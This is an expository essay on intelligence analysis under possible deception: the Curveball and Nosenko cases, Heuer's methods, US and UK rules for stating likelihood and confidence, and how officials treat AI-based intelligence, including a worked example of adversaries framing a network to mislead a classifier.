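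The deputy director's aide told the commission that without Curveball the biological assessment rested on one other human source, "but not much more". The estimate could easily have said that if Curveball was telling the truth, Iraq had mobile laboratories and probably biological weapons, and that if he was not, the agencies could say only that Iraq might have them.

British intelligence made related mistakes. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), or Butler Review, found that intelligence officials had since withdrawn key claims as unreliable, including the claim that Iraq had recently produced biological agents. Butler also criticized an over-reliance on dissident Iraqi sources, according to an Acronym Institute summary, and found that the government's public dossier on Iraqi weapons had left out vital caveats about the limits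 of the intelligence, RFE/RL reported. Brian Jones, a defence intelligence expert, objected to the dossier's certainty, but his superiors overruled him by relying on a sensitive report that officials had kept from him. Both countries later adopted new rules for stating uncertainty.

### Nosenko: years in a cell

Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, offered information to the CIA in Geneva in June 1962 and defected in early 1964. He said he had seen the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union before assassinating President Kennedy in November 1963, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. Moscow would have wanted Washington to believe this. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had also warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him, and senior CIA counterintelligence officers believed Golitsyn.

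In April 1964 the CIA locked Nosenko up and tried to make him confess. It kept him in solitary confinement for more than three years, first in an attic and then in a concrete cell built for him. He admitted some lies but never admitted to being a plant. A confession would have settled the matter against him, and his accusers could attribute his refusal to KGB training, so imprisoning him had almost no chance of clearing him.

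One long CIA report concluded that Nosenko was a plant. In 1968 the agency's Office of Security concluded that he was genuine, and the CIA later freed him, compensated him and hired him as a consultant. John Hart, a retired officer, reviewed the affair in a study the CIA has since declassified. Hart had planned to leave out the names of the officers involved because hindsight might make them look worse than they deserved. He included the names after deciding that the agency had not acted as a single body.

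The CIA's verdict on Nosenko still has critics. A House committee concluded in 1979 that he had lied about Oswald, and Tennent Bagley, his first CIA case officer, argued in a 2007 book that he was a plant. The committee's conclusion is compatible with the CIA's, because a genuine defector can lie about one subject. Whether someone controls a source is a separate question from whether a particular report is true. A plant can tell the truth about most subjects, and Curveball's reports were false even though nobody controlled him.

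### Five ways to judge the same defector

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer later known for his work on analytic methods, feared by 1975 that his position on Nosenko would hold back his career, according to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, a CIA article. In *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), originally a secret article in the agency's journal, he distinguished five lines of reasoning that had led colleagues to opposite conclusions.

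Some officers reasoned from motive. Moscow could have used Nosenko to deny any part in Kennedy's murder, to undercut Golitsyn or to protect a Soviet spy inside the CIA. Motive is worth asking about, because nobody runs an elaborate deception without a reason. But an adversary nearly always has some reason to deceive, so finding one is weak evidence of deception. Denying a part in the murder also can't explain why Nosenko first approached the CIA 17 months before Kennedy died.

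Others looked for anomalies and found many in Nosenko's story. He had exaggerated his rank and invented a telegram recalling him to Moscow. False stories tend to contain mistakes, but people who want asylum also inflate their importance. Hart also found that Nosenko had been drinking around the time of the early meetings and that CIA officers had recorded those meetings poorly. The number of anomalies means little unless it is compared with the number in the stories of defectors whom nobody doubts.

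A third approach, which Heuer called the litmus test, compares a suspect source with a trusted one, in this case Golitsyn. This can be very powerful if the trusted source is right, but any error in that source carries over to the verdict. Golitsyn knew a good deal about KGB operations, but he insisted that the split between the Soviet Union and China was a sham. The comparison was also lopsided, because when Nosenko contradicted Golitsyn, it looked like an attempt to discredit him, and when they agreed, the KGB could be giving away secrets that Golitsyn had already betrayed.

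An advisor can judge a source by what the adversary would have had to give up if the source were a plant. Nosenko's information helped the Americans find microphones in their Moscow embassy and identify people who had spied for the KGB. A genuine defector is much more likely than a plant to reveal secrets the adversary still values. But it is hard to know which secrets those are, and Nosenko's accusers argued that the KGB had already written off what he revealed. Deceivers also sometimes give up a lot to be believed. During the Second World War, British double agents gave the Germans a great deal of true information so that they would believe the lies.

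Finally, an analyst can work out what else would be true if the source were a plant, and check. If the KGB had sent Nosenko to protect a spy in the CIA, there would be a spy to find, sources who vouched for Nosenko would probably be plants too, and later defectors might know of the operation. Investigators searched for years without finding such a spy, and later KGB defectors supported Nosenko. Checking these predictions can provide evidence for or against deception, but that evidence may take years to arrive. The checks are useless if the analyst keeps expanding the plot to include each new witness, as Nosenko's accusers tended to do.

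Heuer concluded that Nosenko was genuine and that a thorough analysis should use all five approaches. The approaches based on motive, anomalies and comparison with Golitsyn had made Nosenko look guilty, while those based on cost and prediction favoured him. An editor's note to the article suggests that clearing Nosenko contributed to a later reluctance to suspect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was spying for Moscow.

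### Why being alert to deception may not help

Heuer (1981) had already given a psychological explanation for such mistakes in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*. Deception appeals to analysts as an explanation because it turns blunders and coincidences into an orderly plan, fits the belief that the enemy is devious, and makes them look sophisticated for detecting it. Almost any evidence can be made to fit, so once analysts assume deception, the hypothesis is "almost immune to disconfirmation". Heuer gave the Nosenko case as an example.

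An analyst who becomes suspicious of everything falls back on prior beliefs, which may be wrong. Heuer expected that in practice such an analyst would mostly doubt evidence that contradicts those beliefs. This is dangerous because deceivers usually reinforce what the target already thinks, so evidence that conflicts with it is more likely to be genuine.

The effect can be large. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that the missile unit has moved to the port. One message then reports that it has moved and another that it has not, and each would be nine times more probable if its report were true. The messages cancel out, so the probability stays at 70%, as it does if the analyst is equally suspicious of both. But if the analyst accepts the message that supports the existing view and gives the other a 50% chance of coming from a deceiver who would have sent it wherever the unit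 was, the probability rises to 92%, although the evidence is evenly balanced.

Heuer's historical evidence comes from Barton Whaley, who studied 68 cases of surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of attempts. In ten cases, detailed military plans reached the enemy before an attack. The enemy believed all five fabricated sets but rejected four of the five genuine ones. Ten cases is a small sample, and historians are more likely to record spectacular mistakes than correct calls. Still, the record suggests that the Belgian officials who dismissed Germany's real plans in 1940 were not unusual. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was probably cover for an Egyptian attack.

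Other findings in Heuer's article help explain the trust in Curveball. People tend to either reject a doubtful source outright or accept it and forget their doubts, so they soon treat a source they consider 80% reliable as certain. Additional information generally makes analysts more confident but not more accurate. Impressions can also persist after the evidence for them is discredited, and Heuer warned that information from a double agent may remain influential even after the agent is exposed.

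A lack of evidence of deception is particularly hard to interpret. Heuer's later book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), advises analysts to search systematically for signs of deception before rejecting the possibility, since a skilled deceiver leaves few. This is sensible, but it comes close to the reasoning that kept Nosenko in his cell, in which a lack of proof could itself count as a sign of skill.

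Bayes' rule shows when passing a check is evidence of deception. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a source is a plant, and a check would expose half of all plants without ever wrongly accusing a genuine source. If the source passes, the probability of deception falls to 18%. If plants are so skilled that the check would expose only one in twenty, it falls to 29%. Passing is then almost worthless as evidence that the source is genuine, but it still isn't evidence of deception. It would be only if genuine sources were more likely than plants to fail the check, for example because honest witnesses make more small mistakes than rehearsed ones.

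### Checklists for deception

Heuer and Randolph Pherson's handbook of analytic techniques turns these concerns into four checklists. Analysts know them by their acronyms: MOM (motive, opportunity and means), POP (past opposition practices), MOSES (manipulability of sources) and EVE (evaluation of evidence). Applied with hindsight, they give mixed answers in both cases:

| Checklist and main question | Curveball | Nosenko |
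|---|---|---|
| MOM: What would a deceiver gain, by what channel and at what risk? | He wanted asylum, and his reports came through one foreign service | Moscow had several possible motives, but would have risked what a KGB officer knew |
| POP: Has this adversary deceived in this way before? | Iraq had hidden weapons programmes | The KGB had a long record of deception |
| MOSES: Could someone control the source, and does the source have real access? | No US agency had verified his access | The CIA could question him at will, but struggled to verify his career |
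| EVE: Do the reports survive checking against other kinds of evidence? | Satellite images contradicted him | Some of his leads proved correct |

Before the war, questions about access and conflicting evidence would have raised doubts about Curveball. The question about past practice would have made matters worse, because analysts ignored the satellite images on the grounds that Iraq had a record of hiding weapons. The checklists work best if the analyst applies them separately to everyone who might be deceiving, including the source. They include no method for weighing the answers.

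*Spook Heuristics* (Raymond, 2026), an essay on intelligence methods by an outsider to the profession, recommends that analysts write down what should be visible if a report is true, then record the misses. This would make the evidence checklist stricter. In Curveball's case, analysts would have recorded the wall as a miss.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's best-known remedy is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which his 1999 book sets out in eight steps. The analyst lists all reasonable hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis can't help choose between them, so the analyst sets it aside. The analyst tries to disprove hypotheses rather than confirm them, provisionally favours the one with the least evidence against it, and then checks how the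 conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or deceptive. The final report covers all the hypotheses and names future events that would change the ranking.

ACH's check on critical items would have exposed the dependence on Curveball. But its scoring can favor a deception hypothesis by default, because "the adversary is deceiving us" is consistent with nearly everything and so little evidence counts against it. The analyst needs to specify what the deceiver wants and would do, so that some evidence could count against the hypothesis. Stech and Elsässer's version of ACH addresses part of the problem by treating ordinary errors separately.

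Dhami and colleagues point out that ACH can also depart from Bayes' rule, for instance when some hypotheses start out much more probable than others. American and British government handbooks both recommend ACH, and Dhami and colleagues find its popularity surprising given how little research had tested it.

Tests of the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) have so far been discouraging. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts recently trained in ACH with others from the same cohort who were not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate and less coherent (they more often broke the rules of probability). Statistical corrections helped far more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging across analysts,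 reduced the mean error by 61%.

One possible reason is that the trained analysts did not follow every step of the method. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, found this by studying the written work of the same experiment's 50 analysts. The study also found mixed evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and signs that it could increase inconsistency and error. Because both papers use the same analysts, they amount to one test of the method.

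A separate experiment, reported in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), came closer to the problem of suspect sources because the evidence varied in the reliability of its source and the credibility of its content. Participants who used ACH made judgments that were no more coherent than those of participants who used no technique. Martha Whitesmith also found in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias in an intelligence scenario. An earlier and smaller study by Paul Lehner and colleagues did find a reduction, but only among people without experience as analysts.

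These experiments mostly test how people weigh evidence once they have a list of hypotheses. The analysts who handled Curveball had a different problem. They readily considered that Iraq might be deceiving them but gave too little thought to whether Curveball was. ACH might still help by prompting someone to write down that second possibility. Even if it does, the results give an AI advisor little reason to choose between hypotheses by counting inconsistencies when it could estimate likelihood ratios and combine them by formula.

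## American and British standards for stating uncertainty in intelligence

After the intelligence failure over Iraq, the American and British governments wrote detailed rules for how their intelligence analysts should put likelihoods into words. The rules address human analysts, but an AI advisor whose assessments feed into official reports would presumably have to meet them too.

### Intelligence Community Directive 203

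The American rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. An analyst who states a likelihood must use one of two sets of seven terms, each tied to a range of percentages. The British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), also has seven steps:

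| US range | US terms (either set) | UK range | UK term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance; remote | above 0 to about 5% | remote chance |
| 5–20% | very unlikely; highly improbable | about 10–20% | highly unlikely |
| 20–45% | unlikely; improbable | about 25–35% | unlikely |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance; roughly even odds | about 40% to under 50% | realistic possibility |
| 55–80% | likely; probable | about 55–75% | likely or probable |
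| 80–95% | very likely; highly probable | about 80–90% | highly likely |
| 95–99% | almost certain; nearly certain | about 95% to under 100% | almost certain |

American analysts report confidence separately from likelihood. ODNI says confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of sources, and on how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the unit has probably moved" breaks this rule, and a hurried reader could easily remember only that the analysts were highly confident the unit had moved.

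Analysts also have to explain where their uncertainty comes from, such as old information or a gap in coverage, and how it affects the judgement. If an assumption is the "linchpin" of the argument, they should state it and say what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should name indicators that would change the judgement if observed. They should also assess plausible alternative explanations. If these rules had applied in 2002, the Iraq estimate would have had to show how much it depended on Curveball.

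Deception appears in the directive only once, in a list of factors that can affect the quality of a source. The list includes "possible denial and deception" along with the age of the information and the source's access, motives and bias. (Denial means hiding things from the other side's intelligence collection.) Analysts should describe these factors to the reader, but the directive gives no method for turning them into a likelihood or a confidence level.

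Under the directive, analysts should give every judgement that would be useful to the reader, and should not avoid a difficult one to reduce the risk of being wrong. An advisor that told the commander "I can't assess this, because the main source may be compromised" would fail this standard, since it could still give a likelihood and explain how weak the basis for it was.

These rules have barely changed since 2015. Later technical amendments require annual training and protect the independence of the ombuds, the official who hears complaints about bias or political pressure. *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list kept by the Federation of American Scientists, still showed the 2015 directive in July 2026, with no replacement.

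### The British version

Unlike the American scale, the British Yardstick has gaps between its ranges, and both of the commander's main figures for the port fall into these gaps. The 52% likelihood lies between "realistic possibility" and "likely", and the 79% that applies if the message is genuine lies between "likely" and "highly likely". The UK government also tells analysts to use the terms instead of numbers, because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data and a figure such as 55% might look too precise.

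British analysts add an Analytical Confidence Rating of High, Moderate or Low. They choose the rating using a tool that assesses the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. A supporting statement then gives the specific source and effect of the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how to increase confidence. This statement is probably the most useful part of either system when an analyst suspects deception, because it is an obvious place to say that a message may be a plant.

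The guidance also warns against sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which seem to make a judgement but leave it unclear. A conditional report can avoid this by attaching a Yardstick term to each branch.

A companion document, the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), asks analysts to consider how possible denial and deception affects their analysis, and to tell readers which sources matter most. PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards across the British agencies. The British standards are less strict about assumptions than the American directive, since they say analysts "may" state a linchpin assumption, while the directive says they "should". But they require judgements to be falsifiable, with a hypothesis, a probability term and a timeframe. "The unit may be at the port" would fail because it has no probability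 term or timeframe.

### Grading the source and the information separately

Often someone has graded a raw report before the analyst sees it. NATO forces and many police services use a code of one letter and one number, known as the Admiralty or NATO system:

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | completely reliable | 1 | confirmed by other sources |
| B | usually reliable | 2 | probably true |
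| C | fairly reliable | 3 | possibly true |
| D | not usually reliable | 4 | doubtful |
| E | unreliable | 5 | improbable |
| F | no basis for judging reliability | 6 | no basis for judging truth |

The two grades are meant to be independent. As the Nosenko case showed, whether to trust a source and whether to believe a particular report are separate questions, so a known liar whose story others have confirmed would get E1.

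The code works less well against an adversary who understands it. If the radio channel at the port has carried accurate messages for a year and the intercept fits what else is known, an analyst might grade it B2, "usually reliable" and "probably true". But a patient deceiver would have built up the same record. A second planted message could even raise the information grade to 1, unless the analyst checks that the confirmation is independent. Grading the intercept F6 would avoid false reassurance, but the code has no grade for "possibly under the adversary's control", so the commander could not tell the intercept from a report by an unknown source whom nobody suspects.

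In a 1976 experiment, analysts at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency gave both a percentage for the probability of a judgement and a letter for their confidence in the source material. The agency dropped the scheme, according to a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI (2024) released.

Newer standards for police and other analysts address uncertainty in more general terms. *Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026), from the International Association of Law Enforcement Intelligence Analysts (IALEIA), extends the association's earlier rules to fields such as defence, finance and cyber security. It makes managing uncertainty part of an analyst's basic competence and makes managers responsible for governing AI tools. The 25 topics it recommends for a basic 40-hour training course include logical fallacies and evaluating information, but not deception.

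### What readers make of the words

A standard vocabulary is useful only if readers understand the terms as the writer meant them. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 924 members of the public, mostly Australians. Participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers meant. One group saw only the words. Of the other groups, one could click a link to the official table, one could hover over the term to see its range, and one saw the range in brackets beside the term.

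The researchers measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one, dividing the part the two ranges shared by the whole span they covered. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this penalizes precision. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is entirely within the official 55–80%, yet scores only 60%. They reanalysed the data using the share of the reader's own range that fell within the official one:

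| What readers saw | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimate within official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

On every measure, putting the numbers beside the words helped far more than making them available elsewhere. One reason is that fewer than half of the people given a link to the table clicked it. Even those who did reached only 44% overlap on the original measure, perhaps because they opened the table for an average of only two of the eight statements.

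In the port example, the updated probability that the intercept is a plant is 56%, which is "likely" on both scales. Readers still took "likely" to mean about 73% on average, so a commander who saw only the word would probably overestimate the danger of deception. "Unlikely", the term for the likelihood of a move if the message is a plant, had the lowest agreement of the four terms.

Earlier experiments by David Budescu and colleagues on reports from the UN's climate panel found the same pattern, but with less agreement overall. Wintle and colleagues report that in one experiment, readers' best estimates fell within the panel's ranges 30% of the time with numbers in brackets, 19% with a table and 21% with neither. The panel's ranges overlap, with "likely" covering everything above 66%, including "very likely". This may explain some of the difference from the intelligence results.

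Another remedy is to change the ranges to fit how people already use the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) note that official vocabularies vary greatly between organizations and that few have been tested. They built alternatives from the meanings people gave to the terms. Their participants included a small group of Canadian intelligence analysts, whose meanings did not match the official ones. Wintle and colleagues found a closer match among the public, though their readers also took "almost certainly" to mean something less certain than the directive's definition.

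Analysts may not keep to the official terms. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, found that they use a wide variety of language for uncertainty. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst estimates that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the directive's framework. The analyst wants four bands instead of seven, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points.

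That complaint is reasonable about effort but weaker about accuracy. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which forecasters of similar events could use nine to twelve levels of probability. An AI advisor can also apply a fixed vocabulary every time without extra effort, so the reason for using fewer bands would have to be that they help its readers.

Analysts may resist numbers less as they use them. A Canadian intelligence unit put figures out of ten beside its verbal judgements from 2004 to 2011. Its head, Alan Barnes, reported that analysts objected at first because the figures might look like scientific measurements, but grew used to them and paid more attention to their judgements.

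### Whether readers can tell confidence from likelihood

Confidence levels have caused more trouble than likelihood terms. The National Intelligence University paper, which covers events up to April 2019, found that the 2007 version of Directive 203 required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the term. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but they disagreed about the criteria for each level. All of them put the quality of sources first, while only some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. The same suspect intercept could therefore have lowered the confidence level at one agency and left it unchanged at another.

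Senior readers complained, especially about reports that put likelihood and confidence in one sentence. In 2013 a deputy director of national intelligence ordered analysts on the main products to separate the two, and the 2015 directive made this a general rule. The confusion continued, according to the paper that ODNI released. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, and "moderate" seemed to have become the default for most reports. The paper put four options to colleagues: improve the guidance, rebuild the system, replace it or leave it alone.

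Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about whether probability and confidence are independent. The paper gives an invented example of a nonsensical report, which says that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then adds "low confidence in this judgment". But *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) recounts how CIA director Michael Hayden gave President George W. Bush much the same combination in 2007. Hayden was virtually certain that a site in Syria called al-Kibar was part of a nuclear weapons programme, but he reported low confidence because he could not find the other facilities that such a programme needs. Bush decided not to strike because his policy of acting first required solid evidence of an imminent threat.

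Friedman and Zeckhauser try to resolve the confusion by dividing confidence into three questions. Each has a different answer at the port:

- How much does the judgement depend on what the analyst believed beforehand? Quite heavily. If the advisor had started from 50% instead of 30%, it would now report 72% instead of 52%.
- How widely could reasonable people disagree? The earlier range of 43% to 67%, for different risks of deception, covers three of the American bands.
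- How far could new information move the judgement? A check on whether the message was genuine would move it to 79% or 30%.

This also helps with the dispute over combining "almost certainly" with "low confidence". The combination makes sense if low confidence means that the judgement rests mostly on prior beliefs, as Hayden's did, but much less sense if it means that new information could easily overturn the judgement. An advisor's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold after a check. At 97%, it can expect at most a 6% chance that the check will lower its probability to 50% or less. If it suspects a plant that could easily reverse its conclusion, its probability should therefore already be below 97%.

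Trained readers seem able to use these distinctions. In a survey experiment with national security officials recruited through the National War College in Washington, Friedman and Zeckhauser found that each of the three kinds of confidence separately affected how the officials judged high-stakes decisions. In a second experiment, people without intelligence experience could also tell the three apart when making political forecasts.

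Confidence labels work less well when they are given without explanation. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, gave people descriptions of three overseas military operations, along with analysts' judgements, and asked whether they would approve or delay each one. Across two experiments with 275 and 796 participants, adding numerical ranges helped people interpret the likelihood terms but not the confidence levels, even when the width of the range varied with the analyst's confidence. In a third experiment with 510 people, explaining the source of the analyst's uncertainty brought approval more closely into line with the stated confidence. An advisor therefore has good reason to tell the commander why its confidence is low, although the result does not show how readers respond when the reason is deception.

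Giving numbers doesn't remove the problem either. In spring 2011, American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that their estimates ran from 30% or 40% up to 95%, and that President Obama said he found the discussion confusing and even misleading. A spread like this could reflect different evidence, starting assumptions or views of the same source, and the numbers alone cannot show which.

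### The port judgement in official form

An American analyst who accepted the figures worked out earlier might write this for the commander:

> There is a roughly even chance (45–55%) that the missile unit has moved to the port. We have low confidence in this judgment. It rests mainly on one intercepted message, and the adversary may control the channel. Our only photograph is two days old and half covered by cloud. The message is likely (55–80%) to be a plant. The unit is likely (55–80%) to be at the port if the message is genuine, and unlikely (20–45%) to be there if it is a plant. We assume that an adversary in control of the channel would have sent this message wherever the unit was. If the adversary would send it only when the unit was elsewhere, the unit is unlikely (20–45%) to be at the port. We will judge a move very likely (80–95%) if a drone finds launchers at the port, and very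 unlikely (5–20%) if it finds none.

This conditional report in official language contains almost everything the commander needs, but the ranges are too wide for an accurate calculation. A commander who took the middle of each range in the third paragraph would calculate a 44% chance that the unit had moved, when the right answer is 52%. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, that error would change the decision whether to hold course or reroute. The directive requires the standard terms but does not forbid exact figures beside them, so an AI advisor could avoid the problem by writing "roughly even chance (52%)".

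A British analyst has to choose a term before writing anything, because 52% is in a gap. "Realistic possibility" stops short of 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%, so either choice puts the judgement on one side of the commander's break-even point. "Likely" is arguably the better fit, since its lower limit is only approximate:

> It is likely that the missile unit has moved to the port. Our analytical confidence is low because the judgement depends on one intercepted message, which the adversary may have planted. If the message is genuine, it is highly likely that the unit has moved. If it was planted, a move is unlikely. Drone imagery of the port would increase our confidence.

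The first sentence would probably mislead the commander. Readers in Wintle and colleagues' experiment took "likely" to mean about 73%, and the commander might assume a similar figure instead of 52%. The British report is shorter and easier to act on, and it directly attributes its low rating to the possible plant. However, it doesn't state how probable the plant is. British analysts must evaluate competing hypotheses and keep a record for audit, but the standards do not clearly require them to give the reader a likelihood for each hypothesis.

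### Should suspicion lower the likelihood, the confidence or both?

Both reports reduce the likelihood from 79% and also give low confidence. Neither set of rules requires doing both. An analyst could technically comply with either one by reporting 79% with low confidence, or 52% with moderate confidence.

Guidance inside the US agencies has tended to treat deception as a matter of confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser reproduce instructions from the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2015 and the National Intelligence Council in 2017 that define confidence partly by the potential for deception. This follows from ODNI's directive, which lists deception as a factor in source quality, which is in turn a factor in confidence. But the directive also calls for the most accurate judgement possible, and an estimate of 79% would not be accurate if the message was probably planted.

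If the stated likelihood leaves out the suspicion of deception, the commander has to correct for it. If rerouting were worthwhile only above 60%, a commander who acted on 79% would reroute, even though the evidence as a whole supports holding course. The "low confidence" label would warn the commander, but it doesn't show how far to adjust the figure or in which direction. If the intercept had indicated that the unit was staying inland, suspecting a plant would raise the likelihood of a move, while confidence would fall just as it does now.

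Expressing the suspicion only in the likelihood creates a different problem. Like 52% alone, "52%, moderate confidence" doesn't show how much the estimate depends on one message, so the commander would have no reason to check that message.

*From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026), written from the methodology lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, proposes a rule for connecting the two measures. The analyst starts from the base rate, meaning how often such events happen in comparable cases, then adjusts it toward their own view of the case, moving further when their confidence is higher. This produces a single probability, which Jackisch argues is what intelligence customers need.

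The port calculation already has this form. Take the 30% prior as the base rate and 79% as the view of someone who trusts the message. If the weight on that view is 44%, the updated probability that the message is genuine, then

$$0.30 + 0.44 \times (0.79 - 0.30) = 0.52$$

The match is exact apart from rounding, but only because the assumed deceiver sends the message whether or not the unit has moved. Against a deceiver who always lies, the estimate could fall below the base rate, which no weight between zero and one would produce. Jackisch's confidence assessment also covers the analyst's expertise and how predictable the subject is, among other factors besides deception.

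Once the likelihood has been lowered to account for low confidence, reporting that confidence beside it can lead the reader to count it twice. A commander who reads "52%, low confidence" may reasonably think that the figure still needs a discount for the suspect message. Applying the same 44% weight a second time gives 0.30 + 0.44 × (0.52 − 0.30), or 40%, and the ships hold course even though the correct estimate of 52% means the missiles are more likely than not to be there.

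Suspicion should therefore affect both the likelihood and the confidence statement. The likelihood should include the chance that the message is a plant, because the commander acts on that number. The confidence statement should give this chance as the main reason the number could change. The advisor also needs to add a sentence such as "the 52% already allows for the possibility that the message is a plant", so that the commander doesn't count the suspicion twice. Neither government's standards require such a sentence.

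## How officials receive intelligence produced with AI

Official standards govern what analysts write, but an official who learns that AI did part of the analysis may trust the result more or less than the wording justifies. In a 2024 exercise, senior British officials were reluctant to act on AI-based intelligence at all. By contrast, American forces reportedly prepared to board a ship in 2026 because of a chatbot's mistake.

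### The Alan Turing Institute study

The British exercise was part of a study by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for senior decision makers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study to find out how analysts should present AI-based intelligence to the people who act on it. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) defines AI-based intelligence as any insight that comes wholly or partly from machine learning, including large language models.

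Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government talked through a simulated election security crisis. The intelligence in the exercise came from an imaginary but technically plausible classification system.

The officials examined the AI-based insights much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration they could understand, from open sources as well as secret ones. A minority asked for technical details, such as how developers had trained the system and how well it had performed.

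Officials generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would therefore use its output to open an investigation or decide what to look for next, but would not take high-stakes action on it alone.

The officials' technical knowledge varied widely, and those who knew most led the conversation, which shut others out of parts of it. One official admitted knowing very little about AI and said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." An official with so little background can't tell whether a warning about a model is routine or serious, so the analyst has to explain what the warning means for the decision.

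The exercise provides limited evidence. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. Hughes and colleagues describe no comparison group that received the same insights from a human source, so their finding of extra scrutiny depends on their own sense of how much scrutiny is usual. They also expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became more familiar, and it is far more familiar now than it was in January 2024.

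The study also explicitly excluded adversarial attacks on AI systems and tampering with them, which Hughes and colleagues recommended for future research. The officials were therefore considering whether a model might be wrong, but not whether someone had deliberately caused the error.

### Would the officials' caution stop a deceiver?

Officials can sensibly trust AI more on events than on causes when errors are accidental. A model can learn to recognize missile launchers from thousands of photographs, but it has far fewer examples of why governments move them. This preference offers less protection against deceivers, who often fake events. The suspect message at the port reports an event, so an official who trusts AI to spot events might accept it too readily.

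Asking for corroboration is a better defence, provided that the adversary doesn't control the corroborating source too. Using both open and secret sources makes such control less likely but does not rule it out. Requiring that people be able to interpret the corroboration does little to help, since any official could have understood Curveball's reports. Interpretability makes it easier to see how someone reached a conclusion, but the evidence behind it may still be false.

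Waiting for corroboration is also risky. If the commander refuses to reroute until a human source confirms the AI advisor's judgement, and no human source can reach the port by tomorrow night, the ships will hold course whatever the advisor reports. That would benefit an adversary who really has moved the missiles there.

### Reducing many metrics to one rating

Officials have little time, and British practice expects them to take an analyst's confidence rating at face value. One interviewee thought that a report that needed "any skill and interpretation" from its reader had gone wrong. Hughes and colleagues therefore propose simplifying the technical information about a model in stages:

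| Stage | Information about the model |
|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | Error rates, precision, recall, origin of the training data, who built the model |
| First simplification | Accuracy and historic consistency |
| Second simplification | One "statistical confidence" rating |
| Final assessment | A likelihood term and a confidence statement, which the rating helps to determine |

Precision is the share of a model's positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Both change with the threshold for reporting a positive result, so a full evaluation can include many numbers that most ministers can't interpret. Combining these numbers is reasonable when the main question is how often the model makes mistakes.

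But the rating can miss deception entirely. Suppose a model flags social media networks that a foreign state secretly runs. When it flags an ordinary network, it is right 92% of the time. An adversary can also frame an innocent domestic group by planting signs of foreign control, and when the model flags a network that someone has tampered with, it is right only 10% of the time. If 2% of the networks it flagged in the past had been tampered with, its overall precision is

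$$0.98 \times 0.92 + 0.02 \times 0.10 \approx 0.90$$

Now the model flags a new network shortly before an election, and the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has framed it. If the flag has a 92% chance of being correct without framing and a 10% chance with it, the overall probability that it is correct is 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 51%. A rating based on the model's record would still correspond to 90%. Checking whether that record has been consistent would not reveal the problem either, because the model may have scored 90% every month for years while the adversary held this deception back for the election.

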